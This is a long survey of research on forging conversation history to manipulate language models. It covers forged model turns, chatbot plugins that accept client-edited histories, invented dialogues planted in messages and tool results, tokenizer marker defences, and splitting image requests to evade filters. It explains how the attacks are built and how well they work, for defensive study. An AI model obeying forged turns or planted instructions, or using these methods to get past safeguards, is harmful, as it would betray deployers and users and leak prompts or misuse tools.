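Attackers who forge a model turn usually want the record to show that the model has already agreed to something, rather than to persuade it of a false fact such as 1 + 1 = 1. A model can check a false fact against what it learned in training, but its only evidence of whether it agreed to a request two turns ago is the message list.

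Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, compared kinds of planted content that differ in a similar way. Some were false facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Lyon, and others were preferences, such as always recommending the programming language Python. After the conversation moved to other subjects, a question tested whether the planted content still affected the answers. The table shows the number of trials in which the content still had an effect at the last turn tested.

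| Model | Last turn tested | False fact | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-coder-3B | 20 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-coder-7B | 20 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All four models kept the preferences, but only Llama and GPT-4o-mini corrected the false facts. Wang suggests that a model can check a fact against knowledge from training but has nothing to check a preference against. The two Qwen models, which specialise in writing code, showed no sign of the false fact immediately after it was planted but affirmed it in every trial at turn 20. The samples are small, so even with five successes in five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate extends down to 57%.

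This supports a distinction between facts and agreements only by analogy, because the study planted its content mainly through system prompts, which developers write so that models will follow them. A model that keeps recommending Python because its system prompt contains that instruction is working as intended. A forged model turn lacks that authority. It can only make it look as if the model has already taken a position, and the model may or may not stick to it.

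### Whether models notice turns they did not write

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a forged agreement. The researchers asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as independent and big-budget video games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven rephrasings. They then inserted text in the model's own turn that argued for one of the options. In one version, they forged a complete earlier answer and had the user ask for a final choice.

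The team measured detection and resistance separately. A model detected the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it flagged some of its earlier text as not its own. It resisted if its final answer differed from the position in the inserted text, whether or not it had detected the insertion.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions that opposed its usual preference, depending on the insertion method, and it never denied writing an unaltered answer. When the researchers forged a complete earlier answer, the model abandoned the forged preference in 28% of trials while still accepting the forged answer as its own. In another 4%, it identified the forgery but followed it anyway. Across eight models, detecting an insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

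Whether models disowned the inserted reasoning and whether they followed it depended on different features of the text. Having another model rephrase the reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to disown it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that models use style to judge authorship. Resistance depended mainly on content. The odds that a model would depart from the inserted position were between 6.5 and 32 times higher when the position contradicted the model's usual preference than when it matched.

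A model can have stable preferences of its own to check a stated preference against, and it sometimes returns to them. Safety training makes it tend to refuse harmful requests, so a forged agreement to something harmful would have to overcome that tendency. If so, forged consent should work best where refusal is weak or the request is borderline. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because a taste in video games is probably much easier to override than a refusal to help with a crime.

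Detection also gives little protection unless someone asks the model to check. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced model turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked unprompted that a turn was not theirs, and they rarely did so. Some of the success at detection came from incidental clues. In one set of transcripts, the test software had left hidden formatting tags in the model's turns, and removing the tags changed how often models disowned the text.

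Some evidence suggests that models are more lenient towards text they take to be their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

### The closest tests with images

All of these experiments used text. In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) tested three vision-language models: Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Phi-3.5-vision. They swapped the user and model labels, so that a harmful request appeared under the model's label and the model had to continue as the user. They also moved the marker that shows where the picture belongs, or left the picture out. Four arrangements of the picture and two of the labels made eight conditions.

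Swapping the labels or moving the picture marker often led to more harmful output, and combining the changes made the attacks more effective. Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to an asymmetry in safety training, which teaches a model to behave well when it writes its own turns but leaves it largely untrained for writing the user's. They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones under all eight conditions, which significantly reduced the attack success rate. This resembles the training experiment needed to test Duan and Qian's hypothesis, but it addresses a different manipulation.

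The label swap changes both the apparent author of the request and the role in which the model writes next. Ye and colleagues changed only the labels on text the model was reading, so both sets of results can be right. A label may have little effect on how the model reads existing text but a large effect on what it writes after the label. However, the swap involves no forged past turn, and a photograph of firearms gave nearly the same results as one of flowers. The experiment is therefore more about the structure of an input that includes a picture than about what the picture shows.

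Stored knowledge can expose a forged answer to 1 + 1, but it would not expose a forged description of a picture, because a model cannot learn from training whether the bicycle in a particular photograph has a bell. The model would have to look at the photograph again. Li and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would do so reliably, because earlier answers made their models' descriptions less faithful.

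## Forged turns in a message list supplied by the client

A client is the program that sends requests to a chat system, such as a developer's script or a web page in a visitor's browser. If the client supplies the message list, whoever controls the client can insert a model turn that never occurred, then send a short, harmless-looking user turn that relies on it.

Suppose a bicycle shop's website has a chatbot with instructions not to offer discounts. A customer asks what a helmet costs, then edits the message list that the browser sends, adding a model turn in which the chatbot offers 30% off to returning customers and asks whether to apply it. The customer's new message just says "yes, please". That message is harmless on its own, and refusing it would contradict the offer that appears earlier in the conversation. A chatbot that only writes text will produce a sentence about a discount,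 but one that can issue voucher codes could cost the shop money.

Duan and Qian write a forged list of n entries as

H_Trojan = [c₁, …, cₙ₋₂, c_forged, c_trigger]

where c_forged is the invented model turn and c_trigger is the user's final message. In a more familiar jailbreak, the harmful material is in the final message itself. The entries before the forged turn can be real or invented, and their purpose is to make it look natural. In the helmet example, n is 3 and the only earlier entry is the question about the price. The whole list travels in one request, so the attacker doesn't need to have had any conversation with the model beforehand.

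### The Context Compliance Attack

Two Microsoft researchers described a simple version of this attack in March 2025 and called it the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker forges a model turn that briefly discusses a sensitive subject, offers to say more, and ends with a yes-or-no question about the forbidden material. The attacker then answers yes in the user's turn. Unlike many earlier jailbreaks, this attack doesn't require carefully engineered wording or an automated search for it.

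Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, tried the attack on 18 models with 11 text tasks, ranging from a profane rant about inflation to instructions for making a poison. They ran five independent trials of each task on each model and checked the outputs by hand. They counted a task as a success for the attacker if any of the five trials produced the restricted content.

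Nearly all the models were vulnerable. The two Llama 2 models resisted every task, but the two newer Llama 3.1 models failed all 11. Russinovich and Salem do not explain the difference. Llama 2's resistance doesn't show that it detected the forged turns, because a model that refuses sensitive subjects very broadly would produce the same result.

A companion article, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), gives results for ten of the tasks and adds two models. The attack succeeded in 162 of the 200 combinations of model and task, including one success shown in brackets. Without Llama 2, it succeeded in 162 of 180, or 90%. It worked on at least six of the ten tasks against every other model.

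Neither account reports how often the models completed the same tasks when asked directly. Some models might write a rant full of swearing or a story about a knife fight without any forged history, so success on those tasks is weak evidence that the attack works. Success with a recipe for a poison is stronger evidence, because models normally refuse such requests. The researchers also didn't test the forged turn's words in a user message, so the results don't show how much the attack depends on labeling those words as the model's.

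Microsoft says the attack does not work on ChatGPT or Copilot, which keep the history on their own servers. This protects the chat products but not the models behind them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were among the models that failed most of the tasks.

### What counting any success does to the rate

If a model fails the task by complying at least once in five independent trials, a model that complies 10% of the time has a 41% chance of failing. The chance rises to 67% for a model that complies 20% of the time and 92% for one that complies 40% of the time. A table of successes and failures therefore doesn't show whether a model that failed complied in one trial or all five.

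Russinovich and Salem say that most tasks succeeded on the first trial, so the success rates for single requests were probably high, but nobody can calculate them without a count of successful trials. Explicit sexual content was the most resistant category, and some models needed up to five trials to produce it.

In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a helper model to forge a dialogue in three parts: a reworded version of a harmful request, a mildly harmful reply attributed to the target model, and a follow-up message asking for more. They tested eight text models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The average attack success rate was 78.8% with one forged dialogue per request, and 94.8% when they tried up to three different dialogues and counted a success in any of them.

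If each attempt independently had a 78.8% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 99% of the time. The observed rate was lower, which suggests that some requests fail with every dialogue.

The number of attempts matters even more when an attacker learns from each failure. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) used one model to write forged dialogues and another to score the target's answers, then used the scores to guide the next attempt. Against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, they obtained seriously harmful answers to 40% of 50 requests within ten attempts, 74% within 50 attempts and 90% within 100. The 90% figure is relevant to an attacker who can easily retry, but it is far too high as an estimate of how often a single forged request will succeed.

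### What the forged reply adds

Miao and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of their dialogues to see which mattered. The table gives the average success rates across the eight models, with one attempt per request.

| What the model received | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reworded request alone | 48.5% |
| Reworded request, forged reply that merely agrees, follow-up | 40.5% |
| Original request, detailed forged reply, follow-up | 57.2% |
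| Reworded request, forged outline, follow-up | 73.3% |
| Detailed forged reply and follow-up, without the first request | 75.6% |
| Reworded request, detailed forged reply, follow-up | 78.8% |

Rewording the request accounts for much of the success, since it worked almost half the time without a forged turn. Adding the detailed reply and the follow-up raised the rate by another 30 percentage points. A forged reply that only agreed to help did worse than no reply, which suggests that the content of a forged history matters more than the model's apparent agreement to help. In the helmet example, a turn that explains the returning-customer scheme and its conditions would probably work better than just "of course".

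The detailed version has a practical weakness as an attack because the helper model has to write a harmful answer first, which already gives the attacker much of what they want. The target then adds an alternative method or adapts the answer to new conditions. The outline version, which worked 73.3% of the time, relies more on the target's knowledge because the forged turn contains only a framework and the target has to supply the details.

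An attacker may not need access to the message list. When Miao and colleagues put all three parts of the dialogue into one user message, the success rate fell by only about four points. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' dialogues produced the most harmful grade of answer for 90% of requests when sent as separate turns, but for only 29% when sent as a single message. However, their search had selected dialogues that worked as separate turns, which favors that format. Miao and colleagues wrote theirs without feedback from the target, so their comparison is fairer. Both studies still show some benefit from separate turns.

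### Newer models

The models in Microsoft's test are now old. The closest test on newer models also used text, but with a different attack. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 forged dialogues that had drawn answers of the most harmful grade from gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to five commercial models. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 5. The table counts scores of 4 or 5, which mean nearly complete or fully detailed harmful instructions.

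| Model | Successful dialogues | Complete refusals or safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 40 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 40 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 of 40 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 40 | 25 |

With 40 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval is about 55–82% for GPT-5 and 9–32% for Claude Opus 4.7, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training for Claude's lower rate, but they had access only to the companies' public interfaces and could not separate the effect of training from that of any filters around the models. The dialogues had also evolved against an OpenAI model, which may have made them more effective against GPT-5, though that would not explain the result for Gemini.

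These rates also don't generalize to all forged dialogues, because all 40 had already succeeded against another model. A random selection would probably have succeeded less often, and dialogues that an attacker adapted to Claude might have succeeded more often. Both Claude models received the same forged turns as the others and refused most of the requests, so accepting a client's message list doesn't necessarily leave a model defenceless.

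*History Anchors* (2026) tested forged actions instead of forged offers. In 100 scenarios, 17 leading models each read a record of earlier actions and chose the next one. When the record contained unsafe actions and the system prompt included an added sentence asking for consistency, the rate of unsafe choices rose from 0% to at least 90% in every flagship model with effective safety training. Smaller reasoning models from the same families were largely unaffected. The added sentence didn't have this effect without the unsafe history.

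Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed its behaviour after one unsafe action in its history, while GPT-5.5 changed only after the third. An attacker who can forge only model turns cannot add the sentence about consistency to the system prompt, but a developer can, and so can a visitor to a website that accepts forged system messages.

### Forged pictures in the model's turn

Duan and Qian aimed their attack, Trojan Horse Prompting, at a preview version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with image generation, which they reached through Google's developer interface. They propose three kinds of forged model turn. The first contains the harmful instructions directly. The second sets up a fictional situation in which a harmful picture seems the natural next step. The third includes a fabricated picture, so that the model appears to have already produced something similar.

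The third is possible because a model entry in Google's format can hold an image as well as text. As a harmless example, suppose an image model has declined to draw a bicycle with a well-known manufacturer's logo. The user could put a photograph of such a bicycle in a forged model turn and ask for the same one in green. This would make it look as though the model had already agreed to draw the logo. If the model can edit earlier pictures, it could also copy the logo from the photograph, and a filter that checks only text would receive just a request for a colour change.

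A user can usually upload the same photograph openly, so a test should compare its effect in a model turn with its effect in a user turn. The photograph might have more effect in a model turn if a provider checks uploads more strictly than pictures its own model has supposedly made. Duan and Qian do not make this comparison. Their paper, dated 24 September 2025, describes a set of prompts covering violence, explicit material, hate and illegal activity, and a scoring method that combines automated analysis with human judgement, but does not report the scores.

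*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026), a later study of ways to protect conversation history, cites the attack as a demonstration that forged model messages bypass safety training. But Duan and Qian's sample pictures show only that the attack can work on one preview model, and the stronger measurements for forged turns all come from work on text.

### Chatbots on public websites

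Kaya and colleagues found that the eight chatbot plugins that keep conversation history in the visitor's browser do not check it when the browser sends it back. About 8,000 websites used these plugins in August 2024. All eight let a visitor forge the chatbot's turns, and seven also accept forged system messages. A visitor to the bicycle shop could therefore invent an offer or add a message in the developer's role announcing a sale. The shop might not find out, because the plugins' dashboards do not show the forged messages.

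The count of 8,000 comes from traces of the plugins in archived web pages and includes chatbots that no longer worked. Of 200 sites checked from the full set of 17 plugins, 125 had a working chatbot.

To test forging in practice, the researchers asked chatbots on 300 randomly selected sites, all using the most popular plugin, to reveal their hidden system prompts. A plain request succeeded on 1% of the sites. When the researchers added a forged message telling the chatbot to reveal its instructions, the request succeeded on 55% of the sites with the message in the model's role and 56% with it in the system role.

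That difference overstates the effect of the role, because the plain request lacked the instructions in the forged message. The researchers also had no copies of the real system prompts. They counted an answer as a success if it contained at least three sentences that looked like developer instructions, so an answer with invented instructions could have counted.

A controlled experiment dealt with both problems. The researchers built a sales chatbot with 35 product pages from a real shop that sells water bottles, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They placed the same hostile instructions in a user turn, a forged model turn or, for the five OpenAI models, a forged system turn. The attacker had three aims:

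- making the chatbot reveal its system prompt;
- making it write computer code, which has nothing to do with selling bottles;
- making it misuse a tool that notifies staff, by posting the attacker's link in a channel that the whole company reads.

The experiment used three system prompts. The basic one told the chatbot to be a helpful sales agent, the restricted one also told it to avoid unrelated tasks, and the strictest also explicitly banned coding. The first two follow wording common in the prompts the researchers had extracted from live sites. Each combination ran ten times, for a total of 2,430 runs. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

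| Attacker's aim | System prompt | User turn | Forged model turn | Forged system turn (OpenAI only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Basic | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Restricted | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Coding banned | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Write code | Basic | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Write code | Restricted | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Write code | Coding banned | 0% | 15% | 24% |
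| Misuse the tool | Basic | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Misuse the tool | Restricted | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| Misuse the tool | Coding banned | 37% | 71% | 60% |

Kaya and colleagues report that forging increases success three- to eightfold on average, but some results in the table fall outside that range. Under the restricted prompt, forged model turns got the chatbot to write code 38% of the time, while user turns never did, so the increase can't be expressed as a multiple. For misuse of the tool, forged model turns less than doubled the rate, partly because the three Google models already misused it in every run when the instructions came from a user.

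The system column covers only OpenAI's models, so it needs a separate comparison. Those models misused the tool in at most 2% of runs when the instructions came in a user turn, and in 30–60% when they came in a forged system turn.

This nearly tests Duan and Qian's explanation, because it puts the same text under different role labels. The results suggest that labels matter, at least for instructions that conflict with a developer's wishes. Two differences limit how far the results apply to jailbreaks. The requests were unauthorised but not dangerous, so refusals depended more on the developer's rules than on safety training. The format also changed with the label, because the user version combined the instructions and the final request in one message while the others used two.

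The 11 models, which include GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also no longer current. The possible consequences have since grown because chatbots can do more. In April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced tools, the researchers found 144 chatbots on it with active tools. Of these, 42 used tools built by the site's own developers for purposes such as tracking orders.

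Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to all eight plugin makers in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its server and adopted stricter default instructions. The second most popular plugin remained vulnerable but began logging a warning when it detected forged messages. Its maker explained that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". The researchers report no fix from the other six. In April 2025, the seven plugins without a fix were on about 5,700 sites.

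### When writing a model turn is legitimate

The plugin maker's reply raises a serious objection to treating every invented turn as an attack. Developers supply model turns to give a model sample answers or restore an old conversation, and they often write a chatbot's greeting, such as "Hi! How can I help you?", which the software records as a model turn. If a provider rejected every turn its model had not generated, all these uses would stop working.

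Safety researchers rely on invented turns too. Wang and colleagues describe tests that give a model a history in which it has already begun to misbehave, to see whether it will continue. Some methods for supervising an untrusted model also edit or replace its output, and work less well if the model can detect the tampering. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about such histories, it labelled the earlier turns as not its own in 88% of cases. They had no genuine examples of its misbehaviour for comparison, so it may have been rejecting the behaviour rather than recognising the forgery. Either way, a model that behaves well because it disowns the history may look safer in such a test than it is.

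The objection is much weaker for website visitors. The bicycle shop's customer needs to write questions but ordinarily has no reason to write the chatbot's answers. The shop's server can add the greeting itself and restore old conversations from its own records. If a plugin's other features modify messages, the server can make those changes too, without accepting whatever the browser sends.

Developers can write model turns for honest or harmful purposes, so checking who wrote a turn does not separate the two. A developer might invent a sample answer to show the model how to lay out a recipe, or forge a promise from the model to explain how to make a poison. A provider that lets developers write model turns therefore has to judge a request by what those turns contain and what the developer asks for next.

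## Forged turns hidden inside one message or document

The bicycle shop's customer could forge the chatbot's offer because the browser sent the message list. If the shop's server keeps the record instead, the customer can only type the next message. But that message can still contain an invented conversation, consisting of a question about a helmet, a reply that looks like the chatbot offering 30% off, and a line accepting the offer. The server correctly stores all of it as one user turn, but the model may treat it as three.

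The stored conversation and the new message reach the model as one sequence, so an attacker can imitate the boundary between two turns. The attacker can copy the model's exact markers, which the software may convert into the same tokens it uses for genuine boundaries. The attacker can also write text that merely looks like a dialogue. Wei and colleagues argue that this works because a model identifies the history by its meaning and doesn't parse the format strictly.

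Some applications remove the genuine boundaries between roles. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes software that fills in a template containing several roles and sends the result as a single user message. The developer's instructions are then part of that message, so an injected turn competes with them "on equal footing".

### Getting a model to repeat a reply it never gave

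Wei and colleagues designed a test called response retrieval to measure whether a model treats an invented exchange as part of the conversation. The model receives one genuine exchange and one invented exchange typed inside a user message, and the user asks it to repeat its most recent reply exactly. If it repeats the invented reply, it has treated the typed exchange as real.

Models often reword what they repeat, so the researchers scored the overlap:

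S(a, m) = |tokens(a) ∩ tokens(m)| / |tokens(m)|

Here a is the model's answer and m is the reply it is compared with, so S is the share of the tokens in m that also appear in a. The forgery succeeds if S is above 0.5 for the invented reply and below 0.5 for the genuine one, so an answer that repeats both replies doesn't count as a success.

The best format tested on GPT-3.5 succeeded in 98 of 100 trials. On seven open models, the best success rates ranged from 82% for InternLM-7B to 99% for Gemma-2-9B. Formats borrowed from other models often worked too. OpenAI's format succeeded 95% of the time on Llama-3-8B, but the format of Vicuna, another open model, succeeded only 1% of the time on Gemma.

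The researchers first placed each invented exchange directly in the message list and dropped those that the model failed to repeat even then. The 98% therefore measures how well a typed forgery works compared with editing the list directly. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

### What the false history changes

Wei and colleagues also tested how an invented history affects later answers by asking models whether they agreed with stereotypes about 24 demographic groups. Vicuna's average agreement rate rose from 7% to 69% when the history contained two invented turns in which it agreed with statements on the same topic. The researchers set those turns through the API, so this result shows the effect of editing the message list.

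The researchers then typed invented turns into a single message, and several models again agreed with statements they normally rejected. When they replaced the role names and separators with blank spaces, only Vicuna-13B's answers still changed noticeably. For the other models, the effect evidently depended on the layout of a conversation as well as the examples of agreement.

The study's jailbreak results are harder to interpret because Wei and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "sorry" or "I can't". That includes answers that wander off the subject, explain how to prevent the crime in question, or agree to help but give no details. When GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful, the success rates fell by up to 15 percentage points, and by less than 6 on average.

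The highest success rates on the Llama models also depended on a second technique, which replaced sensitive words with neutral symbols. On Llama-2-13B, this disguise worked 68% of the time alone and 98% of the time with an invented history. Combining an invented acceptance with a plain demand to ignore instructions worked 0% of the time on Llama-2-13B and 1% on Llama-3-8B. On Vicuna-7B and InternLM-7B, adding the acceptance to the same demand raised the rate from 2% to 66% and from 1% to 83%. Only attacks that disguised the request succeeded on Llama-2-13B. Llama-3-8B was also vulnerable to a popular jailbreak prompt from social media, which worked 70% of the time alone and 80% of the time with an invented acceptance.

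The researchers also compared false history with ordinary role-play by giving four models similar dialogues and openly asking them to continue the conversation as a role-play. Three of the models refused more often than when the dialogue was presented as real history, and attack success rates were 15 to 52 points lower. Role-play worked better than false history on the fourth model, InternLM-7B.

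### Conversations planted in documents and tool results

An outsider can use the same method without talking to the model. Suppose the bicycle shop's chatbot reads product reviews, and a stranger posts a review containing an invented conversation. In it, a customer asks to cancel an order and the chatbot agrees. The review enters the context as a tool result, and the model may treat the invented customer as the real one.

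Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested this in *ChatInject* with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. They used two sets of simulated tasks. InjecAgent checks whether an agent performs the attacker's action after reading a poisoned tool result. AgentDojo has longer tasks, here in banking, travel booking and the workplace chat program Slack, and also checks whether the agent completes the user's task.

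The attacker's text was either a direct command or a seven-turn conversation that made it seem that the user had authorised the harmful action. The researchers presented each in plain text and in the target model's chat format. In the chat format, the command version imitated a system message and a user message, while the conversation version also included invented model turns. The table shows average attack success rates for six open models.

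| Test | Attacker's text | Plain text | Model's chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Command | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| InjecAgent | Invented conversation | 7.7% | 52.3% |
| AgentDojo | Command | 5.2% | 32.1% |
| AgentDojo | Invented conversation | 20.0% | 39.0% |

The chat format raised the average in all four rows. The invented conversation was less consistent. In plain text, it did worse than the command on InjecAgent but better on AgentDojo, while in the chat format it helped on both.

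The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the chat format raised the command's success rate from 0% to 57.3% on GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5% to 17.7% on Grok-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2 is partly protected because its format separates roles only lightly, which gives an attacker less to imitate.

Attackers don't always need to know the target's format. On InjecAgent, commands in the format of the open model Qwen-3 succeeded 29.6% of the time on average against GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 4.4% for plain text. The effect was weaker on AgentDojo, where the same format raised the success rate against Gemini only from 8.2% to 10.1%, and most other borrowed formats lowered it.

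A company that builds on an existing model would also find it difficult to keep its format secret, because retraining the model to use a different format can make its answers worse. In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrained the small model Gemma-2-2B to use Llama 3's format, and its score on a test of answer quality fell from 41.2 to 28.8.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, classify prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text. One of their six classes, structural spoofing, covers text that imitates a trusted source. Its techniques include copied control markers and fabricated dialogue, and they place ChatInject under both. The conversations that Wei and colleagues typed into user messages also fit fabricated dialogue. The classification treats a user message and a tool result as two ways of delivering the same construction. However, it excludes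 attacks that only target a model's safety training, so a jailbreak that uses an invented conversation falls outside it if there are no application instructions to override.

Structural spoofing appeared in 35% of 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks and in 76% of 4,000 sampled from a contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant. This suggests that attackers use it more when they face defences, but the figures cover all structural spoofing, including fake tool results and fake configuration data. They also reflect how often attackers used the technique more than how well it worked, since only about 2% of the contest's distinct entries achieved their aim.

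### Using a genuine history in a later attack

An attacker who can read a conversation may not need to invent one. In *ContextLure*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can see a harmless exchange, perhaps through a malicious plugin, but cannot change it. The attacker later plants one message in a web page, email or tool result, citing something from the exchange as a reason for an unauthorised action. For example, if the shop's customer had told the chatbot about a failed payment, the planted message could present a transfer to the attacker as the way to complete the payment.

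Every earlier turn in this attack is genuine, so checking the conversation history for forgeries would find nothing wrong. The planted message gives the model a false reason to act, whereas ChatInject's imitates a trusted source. In Damianakis and Psounis's classification, giving a false reason is closer to social engineering.

Han and colleagues report in their abstract that ContextLure succeeded 67.4% of the time on AgentDojo. In their main results table, however, 67.4% is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed, and the overall attack success rate is 33.8%. That is only 1.5 points higher than ChatInject's 32.3%, while the benchmark's standard attack reached 20.3%. These results are for the open model Qwen3.5-27B.

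A separate experiment measured how much the genuine history contributed. The standard attack succeeded 24.6% of the time. Citing a detail from the conversation raised this to 29.5%, rewriting the message to sound urgent or important raised it to 38.0%, and doing both raised it to 44.6%. The genuine history therefore added about 5 to 7 points, less than the persuasive wording did.

Han and colleagues used short conversations, each with an unfinished task, that another model had written from customer-service and other task dialogues. Real conversations might give an attacker more personal details to use, or the useful details might be harder to find among irrelevant turns.

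### What filtering the markers prevents

One defence is to stop typed text from becoming a real turn boundary. The tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, has reserved tokens for the markers in a chat template. By default, it usually produces the same reserved token whether the marker's characters come from the template or from a stranger's review. Developers can configure it to split markers in untrusted text into ordinary tokens, or they can delete those markers before the text reaches the tokenizer.

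*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) examined 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded open models. In all of them, text in a user message could produce at least one reserved token. Many tokenizers have a setting meant to prevent this, but 56.6% remained vulnerable with it turned on. The setting covers only markers that the model's publisher has declared special, and publishers often leave out those for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The share still vulnerable was 84.7% for Qwen tokenizers and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

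Yang and colleagues propose a tokenizer that cannot produce reserved tokens from message text. The template inserts its own markers directly as token numbers, and the user's text reaches the model with every character intact. They compared this with deleting markers from the user's text, on five open models, using harmless injected instructions. The table shows how often the injected instructions worked when the system message only described the task.

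| What introduced the instruction | No defence | Markers deleted | Markers kept as ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged model turn and new user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result (two models) | 33.1% | 34.0% | 7.4% |

Filters that delete exact markers miss misspelled ones. As the row for misspelled markers shows, these worked 93% of the time, even though they never become reserved tokens. A forged system turn became more effective with either defence in place, apparently because its text then remained inside the user's live message.

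The reserved tokens mattered much more when the system message also told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, this extra sentence cut the success rate of an undisguised instruction to 4.1%, but a forged turn still worked 98.3% of the time. Filtering out the reserved tokens, so that the markers remained only as ordinary text, reduced the forged turn's success rate to 50.0%. On Ministral-3-8B, the same filtering reduced it from 99.0% to 23.3%.

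Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found a larger effect from the tokens themselves. They planted forged turns in tool results and changed only how the tokenizer encoded the markers, not their characters. They also controlled for the extra tokens this produced. On InjecAgent, encoding the markers as ordinary text lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points for three of four model families.

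On the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the drop was only 8 points. That model recognised the forged turn from its wording while reasoning, and when the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points. This helps reconcile the result with the role-probe experiments, in which style outweighed labels. A model can use both style and labels, and how much each counts depends on the model and the task. The studies also measured success differently. Yang and colleagues looked for a phrase in the model's output, while Zhan and colleagues required an agent to call the attacker's tool.

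Attackers can also adapt to a filter. Zhan and colleagues found ordinary tokens whose internal representations resembled those of reserved markers in three of the four model families. Chang and colleagues changed 10% of the characters in their imitated formats, and the attacks still succeeded more often than plain text on all three models they tested. Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface rejected many messages containing OpenAI's own markers, which limited one attack on GPT-3.5 to a 61% success rate. The attack's success rate reached 100% when it used markers from other companies' models.

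Deleting markers also hurts honest users. Someone debugging a chat application may need to paste its template into a message and ask what is wrong with it. On 200 test questions about text containing markers, models answered 2.2% correctly when a filter deleted the markers and 59.9% when the tokenizer kept them as ordinary text. With no defence, the figure was 8.5%, partly because copying a marker can end the model's turn.

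### Writing inside an uploaded picture

All these experiments used text. A brief search found no study testing whether writing inside an uploaded image can pass as an earlier turn. Wei and colleagues left systems that accept images to later research. Damianakis and Psounis treat an image as another way of delivering text, so they would classify a picture of an invented conversation the same way as a typed one. But their collection contains only text, so it provides no evidence that such a picture would work.

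Models that convert images into embeddings, as Google's Gemma models do, should be immune to copied markers in an image, because text in the image never passes through the tokenizer. A model that can read the text might still mistake it for part of the conversation, as models do with misspelled markers. But people often upload screenshots of chats to ask about them, so the model could more naturally interpret the image as one of those screenshots.

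To find out, researchers could adapt the response retrieval test by putting the invented exchange in a picture, asking the model to repeat its most recent reply, and comparing the result with that for the same exchange typed into a message. Applications that extract text from pictures and add it to the prompt would need a separate test, because the extracted text does pass through the tokenizer and could produce reserved markers.

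## Harmful image requests divided across several turns

Most of the attacks described so far rely on a fabricated turn in the conversation history. A user can also get a forbidden image without fabricating any turns, by asking for it one piece at a time. Each piece passes a text filter that checks only the newest message, and the memory mechanism then combines the pieces into a request that the filter would have blocked.

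### The threshold argument

Zhao and colleagues, who built the simulated image system VisionFlow, explain the weakness with a threshold. Suppose a text filter gives each message a harm score between 0 and 1 and blocks those that score 0.3 or more. It blocks a request that scores 0.9, but if the user divides that request into four parts with equal shares of the harm, each part scores 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.225 and passes. The generator then receives all four parts together.

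In general, if the whole request has a harm score of m and the filter's limit is ω, each of N equal parts scores m/N. All of them pass when

N > m/ω

which here means more than three parts. On these assumptions, a stricter filter only makes the user send more messages. A limit of 0.1 would require ten parts.

The argument assumes that the scores of the parts add up to the score of the whole, and that the user can divide the harm evenly. Either assumption can be wrong. The table gives invented scores for an example in which a user wants a picture of a man stealing a bicycle and the image service forbids pictures of theft.

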